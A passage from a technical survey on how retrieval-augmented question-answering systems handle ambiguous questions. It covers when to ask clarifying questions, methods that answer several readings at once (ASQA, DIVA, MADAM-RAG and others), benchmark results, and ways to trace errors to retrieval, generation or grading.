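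After asking a question, the system has to use the user's reply. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) divides the work into detecting the ambiguity, asking, and answering based on the reply, and provides 5,653 ambiguous questions for testing these steps. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark of 518 examples based on queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu, the system asks one to three questions, rewrites the query to include the replies, and searches again. A second search is usually worth doing because the passages from the first may nearly all concern another reading of the question.

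### The cost of asking too often or too rarely

Every clarifying question takes some of the user's time, and a wrong answer may cost much more. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule, which is to ask when the expected benefit of the reply is greater than the cost of the question. In the simplest case, the system would otherwise answer for the most likely reading, which has probability p. If a wrong answer costs L and a question costs c, it should ask when

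(1 − p) × L > c.

In the earlier example about the actress who played Annie, 60% of users meant the 2014 film, so asking is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times as bad as a clarifying question. If 95% of users meant the same film, a wrong answer would have to be more than 20 times as bad. The rule assumes that the user will reply and that the system will then answer correctly.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow a similar principle, asking when acting on their best guess risks a much worse result than they could achieve with full information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that an assistant using this kind of calculation completed tasks more successfully, and with fewer questions, than assistants that relied on prompts or fine-tuning. How much a question burdens the user can also depend on what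 else they are doing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), one person helps with several tasks at once, so a question about one task takes attention that the others might need.

The same reasoning can help a builder choose a detector. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 questions are ambiguous, and a system picks the wrong reading of an ambiguous question 40% of the time when it doesn't ask. The next table applies the ClariEdge accuracy figures for ambiguous and plainly clear questions. Losses are in units of one clarifying question.

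| Policy | Questions asked | Wrong readings | Total cost if an error costs 3 | Total cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 80 | 240 | 1,600 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| GPT-4o | 172 | 42 | 297 | 1,003 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 407 | 5 | 423 | 514 |
| Fine-tuned Granite | 187 | 7 | 208 | 326 |

When errors do little harm, never asking is better than using either of the large models as a detector. When errors are more serious, GPT-5.6 Sol becomes a better choice than GPT-4o, despite its many unnecessary questions, once an error is more than about 6.5 times as bad as asking a question. A shop's product search and a tool for looking up drug doses might therefore need different detectors, or at least different thresholds. The result also depends on how common ambiguity is. If only 20 questions in 1,000 were ambiguous, GPT-5.6 Sol would ask users to clarify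 about 270 clear questions in order to catch 19 ambiguous ones.

### Whether search agents ask when they should

An agent that controls its own searches can also decide when to stop and ask. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, tested this with 210 questions. For each one, they paired an obscure answer with a similar but more popular alternative and mentioned only features that both shared. The agent could search the web, put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user who had the missing details, or answer. These are GPT-5's results:

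| What GPT-5 could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor questions | 7.6% |
| Search only | 9.5% |
| Search and questions | 13.7% |
| Questions only | 25.2% |
| All the missing details, supplied at the start | 67.9% |

GPT-5 scored 13.7% when it could both search and ask the user questions, the highest of 17 models. It did better when it could only ask, perhaps because searching turned up a popular alternative to the correct answer and it accepted that instead. It used about four of its ten available turns, so it could have asked more questions. In another test, requiring it to ask eight questions before answering raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%.

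Asking more clarifying questions doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. GPT-4o mini asked one in 74% of its turns but answered only 7.1% of the test questions correctly. The scores are low partly because Deng and colleagues revised any test question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking. The gap between 13.7% and 67.9% is more informative because both scores come from the same model on the same questions, without and with the missing details.

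Newer models still ask too rarely. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested models from the first half of 2026 on 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities or factual mistakes in total. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% correctly, and 81.0% when the ambiguities were removed. The models noticed factual mistakes more easily than unclear names, probably because search results contradict a mistake but support each reading of a name.

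Tao and colleagues also compared what the agents did at the ambiguous steps. Agents that searched and then asked got 93.4% of these steps right. Those that guessed with little searching got 56.5%, and those that searched repeatedly and then guessed got 51.9%. The extra searching didn't necessarily do harm, since agents may have searched longest at the hardest steps. But it was no substitute for asking, and the agents had often found several candidates before they guessed. Real users would probably help less than the simulated one, which always had a useful clue to give.

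Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved to 53.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7 asked questions almost twice as often and scored slightly lower. GPT-5.6 Sol's needless questions in the ClariEdge test suggest that instructions can also make a model ask too often. A builder should therefore measure both missed ambiguities and unnecessary questions after changing the prompt.

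### Suggesting a better question

A system can suggest a more specific question for the user to accept, instead of asking what the user meant. Spaeh, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* for questions that a system can't answer, either because it has no suitable tool or because the data contains nothing for a particular value, as with a question about invoices from 2042.

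The method replaces specific values in the user's question with placeholders, as in "How many invoices were processed in [timespan]?" It then looks up similar past questions, both ones the system could answer and ones it couldn't. A language model uses these examples to write a related question that the system should be able to answer, and fills in real values. For example, if a system can't calculate how many days late payments were on average because it has no calculation tool, it could suggest asking for the total number of late invoices. A model labels the past questions by examining how the system handled them, so no one has to label them by hand. In one test, about 500 past questions were enough for useful suggestions.

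Spaeh and colleagues did not test the method on ambiguous questions, but it could be adapted to them. A system could respond to the Georgia question with two specific versions, one about the state and one about the country, and the user would click the one they meant. The system could check that the collection can answer each version before offering it. If the collection covered only the American state, the system would offer only that version, and a user planning a trip to Tbilisi would see immediately that it was about the wrong Georgia.

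## Answering several readings without asking

A system can't always ask the user what they meant. The question may come from an overnight batch job or from another program that can't reply. Even a user who could reply may prefer two short answers to a follow-up question. In these cases, the system can choose one reading, state it and answer it, or it can answer every reading it finds and say when each answer holds.

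### One question answered both ways

*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "When did the US leave the gold standard?" Three dates are defensible. The government suspended the exchange of dollars for gold inside the country in 1933, removed the legal requirement to hold gold behind the currency in 1968, and ended international exchange in 1971. A system that picks one reading could reply:

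> If "leave" means ending international exchange of dollars for gold, the United States left the gold standard in 1971.

A system that covers every reading could reply:

> The date depends on what counts as leaving the gold standard. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at home in 1933, dropped the legal requirement for gold reserves in 1968, and stopped exchanging dollars for gold internationally in 1971.

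The first reply is shorter, and its opening clause lets a user who meant 1933 notice the mismatch, which "1971" alone would not. But users who meant another date still have to ask again.

A reply that answers every reading serves all users, as long as there are only a few readings. Some AmbigQA questions have as many as 46, which is too many for one short reply.

The conditions matter as much as the answers. "1933, 1968 and 1971" contains every date, but a user can't tell which one to use.

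### ASQA: a paragraph for every reading

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) is the benchmark for the longer kind of reply. The researchers hired writers to turn AmbigQA's lists of readings into paragraphs averaging 65 words, for 6,316 questions with at most six readings each. Stelmakh and colleagues argued that a list is often not enough, because people who ask ambiguous questions may not know why there are several answers. For "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", a list gives two names but leaves out the revolution that replaced one ruler with the other.

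ASQA scores a system's paragraph in two ways. ROUGE-L measures how much of its wording matches the human paragraph, in the same order. For Disambig-F1, a small question-answering model reads the system's paragraph and tries to answer each specific version of the question from it. The score is the average word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The overall score is

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L),

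so a system can't fully make up for a low score on one measure with a high score on the other.

Disambig-F1 measures only whether the required answers are present. Adding an invented reading lowers a paragraph's score mainly through ROUGE-L, although the extra answer may also cause errors by the small model.

Disambig-F1 scores also tend to be lower than the share of readings answered. Writers who were given AmbigQA's list of readings scored 77.4, but when Stelmakh and colleagues checked a sample of 45 questions by hand, they found that these writers had answered 94.3% of the readings. Writers who had to find the readings themselves scored 39.0 and answered 52.7%. A system that scores around 40 therefore probably answers about half the readings.

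The best model in the 2022 study, a version of T5 given five retrieved passages, scored 26.4. The passages scored about 45 when treated as the answer, so T5 left out or misstated much of what they contained. When asked who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, it described a 2016 election that never happened and named the loser of the 2017 election as the winner, even though a retrieved passage gave the right name.

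### Tree of Clarifications: splitting the question

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Clarifications*, used GPT-3 to split an ambiguous question into more and more specific ones.

1. Two search systems fetch over 200 Wikipedia passages for the original question.
2. A reranker picks the best few. GPT-3 reads them and writes two to five specific versions of the question, each with an answer.
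3. Each version becomes a branch. The system reranks the passages for that version, and GPT-3 tries to split it further. "What country has the most medals in Olympic history?" might split first by type of medal and then into Summer and Winter Games.
4. GPT-3 checks whether each branch's answer could be a correct answer to the original question, and the system removes those that fail. If the user asks who will host the 2022 World Cup, this check should remove a branch about Russia hosting in 2018, which is accurate but answers a different question.
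5. Once the tree has ten valid branches, or reaches another limit, GPT-3 writes one paragraph from the remaining branches and their passages.

On ASQA, GPT-3 scored 24.2 on Disambig-F1 without retrieval. Most of the gain came from the first two steps and a final paragraph, which raised the score to 31.1 without building a tree. Further splitting raised it to 32.4, and pruning raised it to 33.7.

Pruning reduced the specific questions from 12,838 to 4,239 and raised the average score of their answers from 40.9 to 59.3, but many of the remaining answers were still wrong or incomplete. The method also doesn't check whether a question is ambiguous before splitting it, so a clear question can produce duplicate or irrelevant branches.

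### Retrieving for each reading

Reranking can't recover a passage that the first search missed. *Diversify-verify-adapt* (In et al., 2024) found that the passages from a single retrieval covered every reading for only 34.6% of ASQA questions and covered none for 15.7%. The paper's system, DIVA, lists the possible readings before it selects passages.

1. A language model identifies what makes the question ambiguous, such as its subject, time or place. A second call uses this to write specific versions of the question.
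2. For each version, the system selects the best matches from a broad set of candidate passages, then pools the selections.
3. It computes each passage's average similarity to all the versions and keeps the passages with the highest averages.
4. A model checks, for each version, whether the remaining passages answer it. If they answer none of them, the generator works closed-book. Otherwise it reads all the passages together and writes the reply.

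The table shows results on ASQA with GPT-4 as the generator. In plain RAG, GPT-4 reads the passages from one retrieval together and lists the readings of the question it finds before answering.

| System | Disambig-F1 | DR | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 38.5 | 38.7 | 5.9 |
| Plain RAG | 39.6 | 40.6 | 18.9 |
| Tree of Clarifications | 41.8 | 40.1 | 53.1 |
| DIVA | 42.0 | 42.2 | 27.1 |

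Tree of Clarifications included more correct answers than plain RAG, but its wording matched the human-written paragraphs less well, so its overall score was slightly lower. DIVA did better on both measures and took half as long as the tree. It beat plain RAG by only 2.4 points on Disambig-F1, with 1.4 coming from selecting passages for each reading and 1.0 from the closed-book option. Closed-book GPT-4 was also close behind, probably because ASQA's questions come from Google searches, often about well-known subjects. With a private collection, GPT-4 could answer less from its training data.

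The gain is also small because the passages are hard to find. With passages selected for each reading, the top five covered the answers for 37.0% of questions, up from 35.2%. Using ASQA's own list of readings instead of DIVA's guesses raised this only to 41.5%. Even a perfect list of readings therefore leaves most questions without full coverage, either because the retriever misses the evidence or because five passages are too few.

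DIVA's third step may also remove evidence for a rare reading. Suppose a passage on one reading has similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 to three versions of the question, and a vague overview has 0.5 for all three. The averages are 0.43 and 0.50, so the system would prefer the overview. (These numbers are invented, and real similarities would usually be closer together, since the three versions share most of their words.)

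A model that lists readings from memory may also include some that the collection doesn't cover. *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is HP?" A general model might suggest Hewlett-Packard, horsepower and Harry Potter, but a company's files may never mention Harry Potter. A search for that reading would still return passages, but none would be useful.

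VERDICT reverses the order by retrieving passages before identifying the question's possible readings. It loosens the wording of the question and retrieves 20 passages with one search. A model then reads each passage separately and either writes a specific question that the passage answers, along with the answer, or reports that the passage has no answer. The system groups similar question-answer pairs and keeps the most typical pair from each group. On ASQA, VERDICT scored an average of 23% higher than the best competing method for each model on a version of F1 that requires supporting passages.

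VERDICT searches only once, so it can't include a reading that the search misses. It may also discard a valid reading that only one passage supports, because its grouping step removes outliers to protect against bad passages.

### Naming the conditions before answering

CondAmbigQA keeps the retrieved passages together and has the model first extract from them the conditions that separate the possible answers. The model then answers under each condition and cites the passages that support the answer. For the gold standard question, it would list "domestic exchange", "reserve requirement" and "international exchange" before giving any dates.

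The dataset has 2,000 questions with reference conditions, answers and citations. A language model compares each answer with the reference and scores it from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores for four of the eight models and for all eight together.

| Model | No conditions | Model writes the conditions | Reference conditions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GLM4-Plus | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
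| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Average of all eight | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Li and colleagues report these gains as 11.75% and a further 7.15%. Both are percentage points on the judge's scale, averaged over the models, so the average answer scored only 39 out of 100 even with the reference conditions supplied.

GPT-4o did almost as well with its own conditions as with the reference conditions. The smaller models wrote poorer conditions, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly improved by writing them. GPT-4o's lead is probably overstated because it also drafted the reference conditions and answers, which people then checked and corrected. Part of every model's gain may also come from format, since an answer divided by condition looks more like the reference.

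The method also helped on ASQA questions, where GPT-4o's score rose from 0.374 to 0.471. On CondAmbigQA, GPT-4o averaged 0.17 fewer answers per question than the reference, and GLM4-Plus averaged 1.01 more. Extra answers can split one reading into two or add a reading that the passages don't support.

### One agent for each document

These methods mostly assume that the passages are accurate. On the open web, a second answer may be correct under another reading of the question, or it may be false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test set that contains both kinds of answer. Each of its 500 questions has one to three valid answers and comes with 5.5 documents on average. About 3.8 of these support a valid answer, and the rest are irrelevant or contain a false answer that the researchers inserted.

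In one example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth comes with documents on the basketball player, born in 1963, and a professor, born in 1956. Another document gives the player's year of birth as 1998. A good reply gives 1963 for the player and 1956 for the professor, and leaves out 1998.

The researchers' method, MADAM-RAG, runs one copy of a language model, called an agent, on each document.

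1. Each agent answers the question from its own document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. It is supposed to keep answers about different people and reject those with poor support.
3. Each agent reads the combined answer and may revise its own. The process repeats for up to three rounds and stops early if no agent changes its answer.

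A reply counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and none of the false ones. The table compares MADAM-RAG with the same model reading all the documents in one prompt. AmbigDocs, described earlier, includes different entities that share a name but no deliberately added false information.

| Model | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
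|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG did better in every comparison, but even at its best on RAMDocs it failed on about two thirds of the questions. With Llama on AmbigDocs, it scored 11.4 points higher than Astute RAG, which is the gain the study emphasises, but 4.0 points higher than a single prompt. Astute RAG picks the most reliable group of documents, so it tends to discard valid alternatives.

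Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately with Llama. On RAMDocs, adding the aggregator in the first round raised F1, which here penalizes both missing and false answers, from 59.8 to 68.6. Without an aggregator, two more rounds of debate added only 3.6 points. With one, the share of stated answers that were correct rose only from 67.4% to 68.6% after the first round. Debate helped more on FaithEval, a test with false documents and only one right answer per question, where accuracy rose by 5.3 points. A builder whose main problem is namesakes could probably run a single round.

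The aggregator also made replies more cautious, and they left out slightly more of the valid answers. Wang and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off, since a false answer may do more harm than a missing one. That seems right for planted falsehoods, but if a reply leaves out the reading a user intended, the user may mistake the answer to another reading for the answer to their question.

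The order of documents in RAMDocs could affect the results of any system tested on it. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a correct document comes first in 476 of the 500 sets, while irrelevant ones are mostly at the end. A model that favours the first document therefore has an advantage it would often lack with real search results.

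### Keeping readings apart until the end

All these methods separate the readings before the final reply, but at different stages. The next table compares them with a single prompt. The gains were measured with different scores and test sets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The model-call counts for DIVA, VERDICT and MADAM-RAG are based on the steps described above.

| Method | What it keeps apart | Model calls per question | Gain over one prompt | How it can lose a reading |
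|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions first | Parts of the answer | 1 or 2 | About 12 points on the judge's scale | The model overlooks a condition |
| DIVA | Passage selection | 7 with three readings | 2.4 points of Disambig-F1 | A passage has low average similarity |
| Tree of Clarifications | Passage selection and branches | Under 20 | 2.2 points of Disambig-F1 | Pruning removes a valid branch |
| VERDICT | Passages | 21 with 20 passages | Not measured here | Only one passage supports it |
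| MADAM-RAG | Documents | Up to 18 with five documents | 4.0 to 11.5 points on AmbigDocs | The aggregator leaves it out |

Using a single prompt takes only one model call, but the response can omit a reading just because another has more text. Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that had two valid answers and no false or irrelevant documents. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to eight points as the imbalance grew. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less because the agent with the only document supporting the less common answer still reported that answer.

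Separation helps only if the model extracts the right answer from each document. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) applied a similar method to conflicting Chinese and English documents. It beat single-call models on the original test, but those documents followed such obvious templates that simple hand-written rules extracted every answer correctly. When the researchers rewrote the documents in more natural language, the method did worse than a single call. A version given the right information still scored perfectly, which suggests that extraction failed and that grouping and combining the answers worked.

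*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) reports that in RAMDocs tests, models that judged all the text snippets at once tended to discard too many useful ones. Locating conflicts step by step preserved more. But the step-by-step method aims to remove contradictions, which would be a mistake when snippets conflict because they describe different people with the same name.

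DIVA still gives its generator all the selected passages in one prompt. A stricter design would keep the readings apart during generation too:

1. Retrieve passages for the original question and list the readings they support, adding any that the model can suggest.
2. Merge readings that have the same answer. The prompt for listing interpretations in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes this instruction.
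3. Search separately for each remaining reading, using a question that states its condition.
4. Run the generator once per reading, with only that reading's question and passages.
5. Combine the answers, keeping each one's condition and source, and drop readings for which the search found no evidence.

For the gold standard question, this takes three extra searches and about five model calls: one to list and merge the readings, three to answer them, and one to combine the answers. Unlike the 2020 system, this design doesn't add up the results of the separate runs, so the reading with the most passages doesn't override the others.

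*MisleadQA* found that rival passages rarely mislead a model when the question is specific and the evidence is in the prompt, which is the strongest reason to expect this design to work. A separate search for 1933 may still return text about 1971, but the question given to the generator would rule that text out. No study in the table compares the full design with a single prompt, so its advantage is still an inference. Asking for conditions first adds at most one call, so a builder could start there and add separate searches and generator runs if the replies still omit or merge readings.

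### Search agents that return several answers

Agents that control their own searches could follow the same steps without a fixed pipeline. *SPARC-RAG* (2026) already has a model write a set number of distinct queries and choose word-overlap or dense search for each. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) starts an agent from several queries that each target a different part of the question. Both are designed to gather more evidence for a single meaning of the question. To cover several meanings, they would need instructions to write one query per reading and keep the results separate.

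The closest trained agent is *A²Search*, by Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025). They noticed that standard training penalizes an agent for finding a valid answer that the annotators did not list. They ran five search models 16 times each on about 50,000 questions and collected the answers that differed from the reference. Four other language models then checked whether the retrieved evidence supported these answers. This process found additional valid answers for 19% of the questions.

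The researchers then trained an agent to return all the valid answers in one run. Its reward depends mainly on an F1 score for the list of answers,

F1 = 2 × correct answers given ÷ (answers given + valid answers).

If a question has two valid answers, the reward is 0.67 (2 ÷ 3) for giving one of them, 1 for giving both, and 0.80 (4 ÷ 5) for giving both plus a wrong one. It therefore favours a list with one wrong answer over a list with one missing answer. Both lists would fail under RAMDocs' scoring. The reward also doesn't require the agent to state which reading each answer belongs to, so a builder would need to add that.

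The agent, which has seven billion parameters, averaged 48.4% on this score across four sets of multi-step questions, compared with 46.2% for an earlier agent with 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues targeted any question with several valid answers, including those where different lines of reasoning lead to different results, so only some of the gain concerns ambiguous names or dates.

Multi-step questions make omissions more likely, because an ambiguous name in the first step can lead to a separate chain of searches for each person who has it. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) tests this kind of question and reports that leading models often fail to gather all the evidence they need.

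## Finding out which part of the system failed

A wrong answer looks the same to the user whether the retriever missed the evidence or the generator misread it, and an overall accuracy score doesn't separate these causes. Developers can separate them by running the same questions several times, changing only the text the generator receives, and comparing the scores.

### Five runs of the same questions

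The test needs a few hundred clear questions, each with a known answer and labelled evidence passages.

| Run | What the generator receives | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| A. Closed-book | The question alone | B − A: knowledge the model lacked |
| B. Evidence only | The question and its evidence passages | 100% − B: misreading |
| C. Evidence and neutral text | The evidence, padded to the length of the pipeline's prompt | B − C: harm from length |
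| D. Evidence and distractors | The pipeline's top-k passages, with the evidence added if it is missing | C − D: harm from distraction |
| E. Full pipeline | The pipeline's top-k passages | D − E: harm from failed retrieval |

If the retriever missed the evidence, run D should replace the lowest-ranked passage with that evidence. Runs D and E then have identical prompts for every question where retrieval succeeded, so any difference between their results comes from the questions where it failed. Run C should place the evidence where run D does and use ordinary prose as padding, since long stretches of blank space can lower accuracy by themselves. To test a worst case, a builder could repeat run D with passages that have a high distracting effect. Some of the errors in run B will turn out to be caused by faulty reference answers, so all the errors are worth reading.

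Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, compared conditions close to D and E on 50 news questions, each needing two to four facts from different articles. When the prompt contained all the articles with evidence and 20 others, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. With ten passages retrieved from the full collection, they scored 60%, 48% and 44%. The gap doesn't measure failed retrieval alone, because the first prompt contained whole articles and the second only short excerpts. But all three models still did worse than with whole articles when they were given 200 retrieved passages, which made the two prompts similar in length.

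Questions like these need a stricter measure of recall. The top ten passages included at least one required fact for 82% of questions, but every required fact for only 19%.

### When the passages don't settle the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be right, so checking for sufficiency requires no reference answer, and a system can do it while serving users. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The table shows how five models responded to the same examples, 63 with sufficient text and 52 without.

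| Model | Sufficient: right | Refused | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

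Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely gave a wrong answer when the text was sufficient, but gave one more than a third of the time when the text was insufficient. The models tested date from 2024, and the groups of questions are so small that one question changes a result by almost two percentage points.

Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict. On larger benchmarks, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, because they had learned the answer in training, combined a partial clue with other learned information, or guessed between two options. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence to decide when to refuse, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%.

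Their rule for ambiguous questions requires the text to resolve the ambiguity as well as answer the question, but their example is more lenient. They count passages about two Mias, a basketball player and a volleyball player, as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?" because the passages answer the question for either one. By that standard, passages on Atlanta and Tbilisi would be sufficient for the Georgia question, even though they don't show which answer the user wants.

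Counting only right answers can hide large differences in how systems behave when retrieval fails. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) counts a generator as successful if it answers correctly when retrieval succeeded and refuses when retrieval failed. On HotpotQA questions with a dense retriever, Apertus 8B and Qwen3.5 9B both answered 26.0% correctly. But Apertus refused 3.8% of the questions and Qwen refused 48.9%, so Apertus gave wrong answers to about 70% and Qwen to about 25%. By the paper's definition, Apertus succeeded 11.0% of the time and Qwen 57.4%.

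Refusals can also inflate a score. In another test by Banerjee and colleagues, 12 of 50 questions about research papers had no answer in the papers. Models with retrieval refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% for models that read all the papers. Overall scores were still about equal, because the retrieval models' tendency to refuse helped them on the other 12. A builder should therefore report scores on answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

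### A separate set for ambiguous questions

Ambiguous questions would distort the five runs. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Georgia?" and the labelled evidence is only about Atlanta. The ambiguity doesn't show up in the evidence-only run, and adding passages about Tbilisi lowers the score in a way that looks like ordinary distraction. These questions belong in a separate set that lists every valid answer and the condition that makes it correct.

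If Atlanta is the only reference answer, a grader would mark "Tbilisi" wrong, although it is right for the country. The grader would also mark "Atlanta" right even if the system chose it only because the collection has more text about the state. Joren and colleagues found lucky guesses of this kind. One question asked for the spouse of "a cast member from King of the Mountain", and the passages listed many cast members. Nothing showed which one the question referred to, but a model that guessed the expected one got full credit.

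Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. MuSiQue supplies one reference answer per question, but while building A²Search, Zhang and colleagues found more than one valid answer for 27.6% of the benchmark's training questions.

Existing lists of valid answers need checking too. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes several faults in AmbigQA's lists, including missing readings, wrong answers, and extra answers that fit only a changed version of the question. It corrects and completes the lists for 96 AmbigQA questions and adds four new questions. A builder could realistically check a hundred questions by hand.

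*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) gives criteria for choosing the questions. The ambiguity should be visible in the wording, the readings should be real alternatives that short labels can distinguish, and their answers should differ. The paper also excludes names that nearly everyone understands the same way, since a clarifying question about them would be unnatural. That exclusion suits a test of when to ask for clarification, but a builder should keep some questions with such names, because users who mean the rarer reading are the most likely to get an answer about something else.

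For each response, the grader counts the valid answers, the wrong answers, and the answers that state which reading they apply to. A clarifying question that offers the right readings should count as a success. Running a specific version of the question for each reading also helps. If the system answers "Tbilisi" when asked for the capital of the country of Georgia, but leaves it out when asked for the capital of Georgia, the fault lies in how it handles ambiguity.

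### Tracing an error back through the pipeline

The five runs measure the overall effect of each problem. To find the cause of a particular error, a builder has to look at what each component passed on. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2026) defines 16 types of error in four stages: chunking (cutting documents into passages), retrieval, reranking and generation. The paper's program, RAGEC, first uses a language model to find the wrong answers, then works backwards through the stages.

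1. If more than half of the evidence passages reached the generator, the error belongs to generation. So do errors on questions with no evidence passages, which the generator should usually have refused.
2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped an evidence passage that the retriever had found, the error belongs to reranking.
3. Otherwise, a model lists the key concepts in the question and looks for them in the evidence passages. If fewer than 80% appear there, the error belongs to chunking.
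4. Any remaining error belongs to retrieval.

Chunking caused an error on the question "Why is the Philippines typhoon prone?" The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the retriever scored it too low.

Leung and colleagues ran the program on answers from a pipeline with Llama-3-8B as its generator. DragonBall contains questions about financial, legal and medical documents, and CLAPnq contains questions about Wikipedia.

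| Stage | DragonBall, English | DragonBall, Chinese | CLAPnq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Reranking | 7.1% | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Generation | 32.7% | 28.8% | 76.4% |
| Errors classified | 832 | 1,284 | 1,222 |

CLAPnq comes with passages that people had already selected, so none of the errors on it came from chunking. About half were misreadings of the supplied text. On the English DragonBall set, the program classified only 34 of the 832 errors as invented content.

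These shares are rough. When Leung and colleagues labelled 377 of the English errors by hand, the program had assigned only 57.8% of them to the same stage. The human labellers attributed 43% of the errors to retrieval and 25% to generation, compared with 34% and 32% for the program. Ambiguity also has no separate category. It appears only as one of the reasons a generator should have declined to answer, so a builder who cares about namesakes would need to add a category for them.

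Even rough labels can help identify a useful fix. After the researchers cut the documents at sentence boundaries and gave the generator more passages, accuracy on the English questions rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. Chunking errors fell from 239 to 88 and retrieval errors from 262 to 130, while generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. The researchers made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

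Questions that are hard at one stage are often not hard at the others. *Failing Forward*, presented at the SIGIR conference in 2026, tested this on search queries from four years of a public competition. It classed the worst quarter of queries for each task as hard. The tasks were retrieval, generation, and judging, where the worst queries were those on which a model's ratings of documents differed most from people's. Fewer than 10% of queries were hard for all three tasks, and about half of the hard queries for each task were hard for that task alone. If the tasks were unrelated, that share would be 56% (0.75 × 0.75), so the overlap is only slightly greater than chance.

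However, the generators in that study were small and had no retrieved passages, so their failures mostly reflect gaps in what they learned during training. The study doesn't show whether questions that make retrieval difficult are also hard to answer once the evidence is in the prompt.

### Language models as judges

Grading five runs by hand takes a long time, and string matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, as T5's results showed. Joren and colleagues found that on MuSiQue questions with sufficient text, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60.1% by string matching and 83.4% when a language model judged whether its answers meant the same thing as the reference answers.

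How well such a judge agrees with people depends on the task. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.94 to 0.96 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) on retail questions with well-defined answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of an assistant that answers students' questions about policies, kappa was only 0.14 for correctness. The judge, GPT-5.4, was more lenient than people, giving an average of 1.44 points out of 2 while they gave 1.24. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge was stricter than people on legal questions. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that people rejected.

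The judge's bias may differ between runs, which would distort a comparison more than a constant bias would. In *DKL* (2026), a judge correctly graded about 97% of answers written with retrieved passages but only about 84% of closed-book answers, which tended to be wordier. If all the errors went in one direction, the closed-book score could be off by 16 points and the retrieval score by 3, so part of the difference between runs A and B might come from the judge.

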